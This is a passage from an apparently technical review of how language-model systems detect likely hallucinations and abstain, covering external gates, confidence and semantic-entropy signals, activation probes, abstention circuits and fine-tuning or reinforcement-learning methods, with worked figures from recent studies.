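Training an ordinary model to ignore its memory makes it answer far fewer questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, which teaches models to abstain whenever the retrieved documents do not state the answer. A small model's accuracy fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent, largely because it abstained on questions that other models answered correctly. Part of this loss comes from requiring support in the documents, since the benchmark also accepts correct answers from memory.

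### A gate outside the model

Hintsanen's composite gate leaves the model alone and puts a separate program between it and the user. The program calculates a "support deficit" from three numbers between 0 and 1:

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) / 3

*A* is the agreement among three answers to the same question, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The program abstains if *S* is above 0.55 or if the model, which is instructed to decline when evidence is insufficient, does so.

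The abstention is structural in that the model cannot override the rule. However, the score behind the rule is weak. *C* counts shared words, so "amoxicillin is safe for Ivan" scores well against a passage stating that amoxicillin is *not* safe for Ivan. The score also fails when sources conflict. On these questions, the gate without the instruction let through 70 percent of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because each model kept answering from the same source. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, and even an answer with all three would have a deficit of only 0.54.

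In the main test of 50 questions, the full design gave wrong or unsupported answers to 0 to 4 percent and used about 22 model calls per question. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone gave the same results as the full design. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate reduced failures from three to two.

The gate was more useful in a second test of 100 questions with no accompanying text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained as instructed on only 62, and the gate blocked its answers to the other 38. This is an easy case for the gate because *C* is always zero when there is no text. An external gate seems worth having mainly when the model follows instructions poorly.

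### "Zero hallucination, by construction"

The boldest claim comes from FlowX.AI, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. Răduță and colleagues, who work there, call their design HALO, for Hallucination-Aware Layered Oversight. They accept that any language model can produce unsupported text and argue that the surrounding system can keep it from the user. "By construction" suggests a logical guarantee like that of the database-and-calculator machine. HALO has six layers, and assuming that the software has no bugs, they guarantee the following:

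| Layer | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from approved documents | Nothing about the answer | The search misses a passage, or the model misreads one |
| Fixed workflow with limits on model calls | The program takes only permitted steps | A permitted step produces a false answer |
| Verification | With an exact match, that the value occurs in the document; with a sum check, that the figures add up | The value is the wrong one, or the AI judge errs |
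| Abstention | No answer scoring below the cut-off gets out | A bad answer scores above it |
| Audit log | A record of every step | The user already has the answer |
| Monitoring | Nothing about any single answer | Staff learn of a problem only after errors have accumulated |

The checks in this table that amount to proof cover only narrow claims, such as whether a figure appears in the document. Suppose an invoice shows a total of €1,234.56 and the model returns €1,243.56. An exact search for the returned figure finds nothing, however fluent the answer is. But if the model returns the subtotal instead, the search finds a match and misses the error. HALO also looks for a nearby label such as "Total Due:", a rule of thumb that catches many such errors. No layer proves that the answer to a free-text question follows from the passages.

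Răduță and colleagues write that a hallucination "cannot reach the user unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected", but they acknowledge as a limitation that "a residual escape rate remains". These statements conflict, because an unsupported answer that passes every check reaches the user unflagged.

The paper also bounds the escape rate, the share of unsupported answers that get past every layer, by multiplying the layers' miss rates. This bound holds only if the layers fail independently. If two checks each miss 10 percent of unsupported answers, both miss 1 percent when their mistakes are unrelated, but as many as 10 percent when they miss the same ones. The paper's limitations section says that the AI judge's mistakes remain correlated with the writer's. Extra checks also add false alarms. If two checks each block 8 percent of good answers, together they may block up to 16 percent.

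The evidence covers two of the six layers, text matching and the AI judge. Averaging the two scores was slightly worse at ranking outputs than using the judge alone, which Răduță and colleagues attribute to the averaging. Their case study uses a hypothetical insurance company, and even there the improved system has a hallucination rate of 8 percent before the gate. HALO may well reduce errors in extracting data from forms, where text matching performed best, but no one has shown by proof or measurement that it achieves its aim of "zero hallucination".

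A retrieval system could offer a more modest guarantee by construction. If it displayed only exact quotations, copied by a program from the retrieved documents, it could never misquote a source. A patient would see the sentence about fasting as the hospital wrote it, but would have to judge for herself whether it applied to her operation.

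## Confidence signals in language models

A support check compares an answer with a passage. When a language model answers from memory, there is no passage, so a confidence score has to come from the model's probabilities, the text it produces when asked again, or its internal activations. In this section, "fabricated" usually means "false", because most of the experiments grade answers against a list of correct answers.

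### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of right answers, so that 80 percent of the answers scored 0.8 are right. The usual measure of how far a score departs from this is the expected calibration error, which sorts *n* answers into bins by score and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) · |average score in bin *b* − share right in bin *b*|

A different measure, AUROC, depends only on how the score ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0.5 on average.

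A confidence score can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be misleading if read as the probability that an answer is right. Suppose every right answer scores between 0.96 and 0.99 and every wrong one between 0.91 and 0.95. The AUROC is 1, but a system that abstains below 0.9, which sounds strict, would still give every wrong answer. A cut-off of 0.955 would exclude all the wrong answers and keep all the right ones, but the designer can find that number only by testing the model on questions with known answers.

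### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and an answer of *N* tokens can be scored by its average log-probability:

score = (1/*N*) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Averaging the token probabilities keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they contain more tokens. This signal takes the least extra computation, since the model has to calculate the probabilities anyway, but commercial providers often don't release them.

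The main weakness of using a reply's probability as a confidence signal is that it depends on wording as well as content. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 40 percent, "It's Paris" 35 percent and "France's capital is Paris" 25 percent. All of the probability is on replies with the same meaning, yet no single reply has a probability above 50 percent.

### Stated confidence

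A designer can also have the model state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The designer can request the number along with the answer, or show the model its answer in a second prompt and ask how likely it is to be true. Both methods take little extra computation and work with closed models. But the number is generated text, and it isn't guaranteed to match how often the model is right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25 percent every time scores 0.1875 on average, and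 five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures are not a pure measure of calibration.

Small models are worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, so a cut-off on that score does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. It finds a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in models' activations (the numbers they calculate internally), but the stated confidence follows a nearly unrelated direction in those activations.

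The same stated confidence can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on reading values from pictures of charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 percent, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97 percent of the time and Gemini 84 percent.

Stated confidence can rank answers well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and dropped one whose answer was disputed. The confidence given with each answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek, though these figures are rough because the models made only eight and nine errors. When the researchers used a second prompt to ask DeepSeek whether its answers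 were true, the AUROC was still 0.92. But the scores averaged only 78 percent, although 91 percent of the answers were right, so anyone who took the scores literally would throw away good answers.

Rephrasing the second prompt moved 4 to 9 percent of answers across a cut-off of 0.8, even though the answers themselves were held fixed. The automatic marking had also rejected seven right answers across the two models, and a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

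### Agreement and semantic entropy

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so a poorly supported answer tends to change from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. The simplest agreement score is the share of repeated answers that match the original. In Meyer and colleagues' test, agreement with three extra answers ranked answers less well (AUROC 0.77) than stated confidence did (0.79).

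Comparing exact wordings works poorly once answers are longer than a word or two. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, describe three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten.
2. Another language model sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
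3. A program calculates how spread out the answers are across the groups.

In the simpler of their two versions, *p_c* is the share of answers in group *c*, and

SE = −Σ *p_c* ln *p_c*

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

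Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so seven answers of Sydney, two of Canberra and one of Melbourne would also score 0.80.

Now suppose another model answers "Sydney" all ten times. There is one group, and

SE = −(1 · ln 1) = 0 nats

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the best possible score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would give this answer but abstain with the model that was right seven times out of ten. Agreement measures consistency, which is evidence of truth only to the extent that the model's errors vary.

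The method takes a lot of computation, since the system generates about eleven answers instead of one and then compares them. The grouping can also be wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, where it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models they tested, such as LLaMA 2, are long out of date. They aimed to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they state that the method "does not guarantee factuality" when a model is systematically wrong.

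### Classifiers trained on activations

An engineer with access to a model's activations can train a small classifier, often called a probe, to predict errors from them. She collects questions with known answers, records the model's activations on each, notes whether it answered correctly, and fits a simple formula such as a logistic regression. Most of the work is in collecting the labelled questions. Running the classifier afterwards takes almost no time, and it can predict an error before the model writes its first word, so the system can abstain without drafting an answer.

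That timing may be the classifier's main advantage. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, confidence measured from the output detected errors better than the classifier did. They also tried to correct false answers by pushing the activations along the direction the classifier had found, but this worked in none of the seven models.

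A classifier's characteristic failure is to learn something other than truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark of unsupported content in answers to questions, summaries, and texts written from structured records. For LLaMA-2 7B, 86 percent of the texts written from records contained unsupported content, compared with about half of the answers and summaries. A rule that flagged every text written from records, and nothing else, had an AUROC of 0.71, while the published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75. A classifier could identify the kind of task perfectly from the activations, so a detector can score this well on the benchmark without detecting hallucinations.

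When Dubanowska and colleagues moved a logistic regression from this benchmark to a different question set, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found better transfer in *Too Consistent to Detect*, where they trained classifiers on science questions and tested them on trivia, and vice versa. On errors that varied between attempts, the AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 0.92. The science and trivia sets both consist of short factual questions, so classifiers may transfer between similar questions and fail when the task changes.

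### Consistent errors

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They measured how well each signal separated right answers from these errors, and then from errors that varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROCs were:

| Signal | Consistent errors | Errors that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
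| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Activation classifier | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Activation classifier plus a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance at telling consistent errors from correct answers. Consistent errors have an entropy close to zero almost by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so appear less certain.

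Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while errors that varied between repeated answers became much rarer. Consistent errors should therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Recent models also make consistent errors. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra answers, and Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight.

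The last row of the table adds a classifier that reads a different model's activations as that model processes the answer. This helps because different models tend to be consistently wrong about different things. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. On those questions, checking one model against the other would not reveal the error.

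### Entropy at strict targets

Consistent errors matter most when a designer wants very few wrong answers. The system then answers only the questions with the lowest entropy, and that is where consistent errors collect. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| Semantic entropy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 570 | 30 |
| Medium | 220 | 30 |
| High | 10 | 140 |

The AUROC is a respectable 0.88, but a system that answers only at zero entropy still gets 30 of 600 answers wrong, a selective risk of 5 percent. Entropy cannot go below zero, so there is no stricter cut-off, and a hospital that wanted a risk of 1 percent would need the system to abstain on every question.

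*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral. The study used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medicine). For each question, each model gave one main answer, which a language model graded, and ten more to calculate semantic entropy.

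They trained an activation classifier on 700 questions from each set, chose cut-offs using another 150 and tested them on the remaining 150. For targets between 5 and 30 percent, they measured how far the selective risk on the test questions was from the target. The table gives averages over the four models, with those distances in percentage points. The last row was calculated by averaging the published figures for each model.

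| Score | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: distance | BioASQ: AUROC | BioASQ: distance | MedicalQA: AUROC | MedicalQA: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 | 19 | 0.66 | 28 | 0.62 | 55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 8 | 0.76 | 11 | 0.70 | 41 |
| Activation classifier | 0.80 | 6 | 0.72 | 22 | 0.66 | 49 |
| Semantic entropy and classifier | 0.84 | 5 | 0.74 | 16 | 0.69 | 49 |

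On TriviaQA, the classifier ranked answers slightly less well than semantic entropy but came closer to the targets, so the score with the higher AUROC is not always safer to threshold. With Ministral on BioASQ, no threshold on the entropy-based scores brought selective risk below 15 percent at any useful coverage. With Qwen on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had zero entropy, but the classifier could often tell them apart.

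Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the classifier generally helps. Adding it to token probability clearly improves results, but adding it to semantic entropy improves the averages only on TriviaQA and worsens them on the other two datasets. Some of the large distances on MedicalQA come from methods answering nothing, not from false answers. The models got only 17 to 23 percent of those questions right, and when a method answered nothing, the calculation used the error rate without abstention. Larger models may behave differently.

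### How a model comes to answer or abstain

The signals described so far are used to decide, from outside the model, whether it should answer. Models also abstain on their own, and researchers have begun to trace how.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied when Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. They identified features, which are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. Some "can't answer" features are active by default in any conversation with a user, but other features suppress them when a question contains a familiar name. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it can't find a record of him.

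The researchers then changed the features directly. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made the model express uncertainty. However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes had to be large. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

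The circuit suggests that some false answers arise when a familiar name activates the "known answer" features even though the model has no reliable answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated those features, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

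Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a simpler way to control abstention in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They compared activations for 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether a name was real, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. Adding the average difference in activations to Qwen's middle layers made it abstain more often on invented names, and subtracting it made it abstain less often. Adding the difference also made Qwen wrongly abstain more often on real names.

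Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used questions with no answer, or with the necessary information missing, alongside answerable ones. Just before a model writes its first token, they compared its highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention:

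Δ = highest answer score − highest abstention score

The model tends to answer if Δ is zero or more, and the sign of Δ correctly predicted whether the full reply gave an answer in 97.6 percent of cases. Δ was zero or more on an average of 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for Qwen 9B to 41 percent for Gemma 4B.

To find which parts of a model promote answering or abstention, researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward block, the components that make up the model's layers. They trained the gates to widen the gap in Δ between answerable and unanswerable questions, while a second training objective pushed all the gates open or all of them shut. The components whose gates resisted that push form the circuit, typically about 5 percent of the total. Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers. Those that promote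 abstention tend to come later, often too late to reverse the decision to answer.

Amplifying the components by a factor of up to three shifted the balance:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold nearly eliminated false abstentions, but even amplifying the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions. Each change reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

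The labels also oversimplify what the components do. Switching off the answer-promoting components mostly turned abstentions into answers, apparently because these components also help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

A small network that takes each component's contribution as a separate input makes better decisions than Δ alone. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69 to 81 percent and cut false abstentions from 32 to 13 percent. But Nguyen and colleagues did not study false answers to answerable questions, so the circuit might not detect a confident wrong answer such as Sydney.

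This account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstention is the default and recognition overrides it, whereas in the ten smaller models the push to answer builds first. The difference may come from the models, the questions or the methods.

### Why no score is a guarantee

Every score in this section depends only on the question and the model, and neither contains the facts. If a model whose training ended in early November 2021 is asked who the chancellor of Germany is, the answer "Angela Merkel" is true later that month but false in January 2022. The token probabilities, stated confidence, spread of repeated answers and activations are the same in both months, apart from chance variation in sampling. An abstention rule based on these scores that allows the answer in November will therefore also allow it in January, and adding a second model trained on the same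 text would not prevent this.

A model can also be confident but wrong about facts that never change, if its training text had them wrong. A confidence score therefore cannot guarantee that any single answer is correct, although it can be used with a calibration set to bound the average selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions the system chooses to answer.

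## Training language models to say "I don't know"

A developer can also try to train the model itself to say "I don't know", without a separate program to stop it from answering. Whether this can work depends on why models fabricate answers. Here, a fabricated answer is a false one or, if the question has no answer, any definite reply.

### Why pretraining produces false answers

In pretraining, the first round of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved that this leads to false answers even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their main example is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a birthday from a person's name, so the date has to be in the training text.

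Suppose the training text contains *N* replies to questions about people's birthdays, some of them dates and some "I don't know". A person is a singleton if the text gives their birthday exactly once, and the singleton rate *sr* is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

In this formula, the error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million replies and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a false date at least 18 percent of the time. With only 10,000 replies, the correction for sample size is about 90 points, which makes the bound useless.

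Kalai and colleagues' proof uses singletons to estimate how much the training data leaves out, based on a result by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about a fifth. In the same way, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data estimates how often a question will be about someone whose birthday is missing from it.

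The bound depends on calibration, which *δ* measures. For the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/364, *δ* is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, so it must be badly calibrated. All of its output is above the cut-off, but if only a tenth of the training replies are abstentions, *δ* is 0.9 and the bound disappears. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because whenever *δ* is above zero, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would fit the text better. Roughly, a model that fits the text well gives dates as often as the text does, even for people who don't appear in it.

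The newer theorem shows that adding many "I don't know" responses to the training text cannot eliminate fabricated answers from calibrated models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had a similar bound but left this possibility open because it did not include questions or abstentions.

The singleton bound applies only to facts that follow no pattern. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in their training text. Models also make errors that the bound doesn't cover, such as miscounting letters. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

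### Why later training can preserve guessing

After pretraining, developers can train a model to abstain more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and an abstention earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains a hallucination.

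A less reliable model can therefore score higher on accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of the 4,326 short factual questions mentioned earlier and gets more than three-quarters wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that it still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining, where *t* is a confidence target stated in the question. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

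*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the target.

| Target *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which contradicts its own formula. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 has 3.)

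Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question lets one model serve users with different needs. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to rank high on a leaderboard would leave it out. When penalties were stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty level.

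The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. These scores mean that selective risk was above 25 percent at a penalty of 3 and above 10 percent at 9.

The mathematics of this argument is hard to dispute, but the experiment doesn't test whether new scoring rules would change what companies build.

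### Prompts that invite abstention

The simplest way to get more abstentions is to ask for them in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt with three parts: an instruction to state confidence, a payoff scheme of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and a list of five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is better than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 70 percent.

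The questions came from PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, it then had to give its best guess. These guesses show how many correct answers the model withheld by abstaining, which most studies of abstention cannot measure directly.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Prompt inviting "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 53% |
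| | Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 18% |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Prompt inviting "I don't know" | 70% | 32.5% | 16% |
| | Cut-off on stated confidence | 71% | 33.0% | 15% |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt inviting "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99% |
| | Cut-off on stated confidence | 45% | 57.1% | 36% |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% | 20% |

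Simply inviting a model to abstain has unpredictable effects. It made Llama abstain on almost every question and made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. I-CALM avoids these extremes, but a simple cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better with GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved on that cut-off by an average of 28.7 percent on a measure of how well abstentions target errors. The individual changes were −8, +16 and +78 percent, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, an old and small model.

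The models also don't follow the payoffs literally. In a version of the prompt without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini abstain unless it was more than 99 percent sure, but its selective risk stayed at about 42 percent. When the prompt offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the best strategy was to abstain every time, but the model still gave about two-thirds of its right answers. The numbers in such a prompt seem to work as a general hint to be careful rather than as a setting for the error rate.

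### Fine-tuning on known and unknown questions

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can change the model's behavior more permanently. In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, the developer first tests which questions the model can answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of R-Tuning for comparison in which the model answers each training question 256 times. If none of the answers is right, the developer replaces the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". The model then learns to imitate this mixture of answers and abstentions.

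The method has an awkward dependence on timing, because the labels describe what one version of the model knew, and fine-tuning produces a different version. It can also make the model too cautious. Wei and colleagues compared it with other kinds of training on four sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B without any documents, the averages were as follows, with selective risk calculated from the other columns:

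| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning reduced Llama's wrong answers from 53 to 34 percent of all questions, but right answers fell in the same proportion, so the answers the model still gave were no more reliable than before. With Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning lowered selective risk from 73 to 54 percent, but the model then answered only about a fifth of the questions, and its right answers fell from 22.7 to 9.8 percent of all questions.

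### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues used a method that generates a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose a group of ten replies contains two right answers, five wrong answers and three replies of "I don't know". If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, training discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. TruthRL instead gives abstentions a reward of 0. The average reward is then −0.3, so the abstentions score above average and training makes them more likely. In general, this reward encourages abstention exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group,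 which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

The table shows that abstention disappeared with the right-or-wrong reward, as expected from the argument about grading. With TruthRL's reward, Llama answered 20.5 percent of questions wrongly and lost almost no right answers overall. With retrieved documents, on the CRAG benchmark, its wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent and its right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent. These are good results for a simple method, although 40 percent of the answers Llama gave without documents were still wrong.

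Training of this kind can also get stuck. If every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards equal the average, so the model gets no signal to start answering again. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a penalty for errors made the typical probability of answering collapse within ten training steps. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which every reply is an answer. Changing the penalty for abstaining then shifts all the rewards equally, and comparing them with the average cancels the change. In that paper, reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results that varied between runs, while a separately trained program for choosing which answers to show raised coverage and lowered selective risk.

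Another option is to reward calibrated confidence and leave the decision to abstain for later. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed having the model state a probability *p* with each answer, and subtracting the answer's Brier score from its reward as a penalty. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The model therefore earns most by stating its real chance of being right, at least on questions like those in its training.

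### Comparing training with a cut-off

A model trained to abstain may do better because it has learned when to abstain, or simply because it has learned to answer better. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two effects by counting errors:

errors left = errors at the start − net errors corrected − errors withheld

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 300 questions, including 240 it originally got wrong, and corrects 35 other answers. It then makes 125 errors in 700 answers, a selective risk of 18 percent. Without the corrections, the risk would be 23 percent, even though the abstentions would be the same.

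The researchers tested TruthRL on three models and three question sets. They compared it with the same models before training, set to abstain when semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement among repeated answers, passed a cut-off. At the same coverage, an average of 84 percent of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong, compared with 85 percent for the cut-off. The two methods were about equally good at choosing when to abstain, so TruthRL's advantage came from better answers.

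This suggests training a model only for accuracy and using a cut-off outside the model to decide when it abstains. The researchers trained with the right-or-wrong reward, used an activation classifier for abstention, and compared the result with three methods that train models to abstain. The table gives average selective risk, with coverage matched within each row.

| Training method | Model trained to abstain | Original model, entropy cut-off | Model trained for accuracy, classifier cut-off |
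|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Even the original model with a cut-off did better than models trained with R-Tuning or UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method. Results against TruthRL were close. The model trained for accuracy had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL and two variants that used different rewards for abstaining. Its average advantage was due to Qwen3-8B, and it did slightly worse on the other two models.

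A cut-off gives more control than training because it can be moved to any level without retraining. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 would in theory raise the confidence needed for an answer from 25 to 75 percent, but for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, it lowered coverage only from 79 to 77 percent.

These results also complicate the case against right-or-wrong grading. Such a reward teaches a model to guess, but a system that uses the model can still be cautious if a separate component filters which guesses to show. One drawback is that accuracy training sometimes weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, so the classifier has to be retrained afterwards.

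### Questions that have no answer

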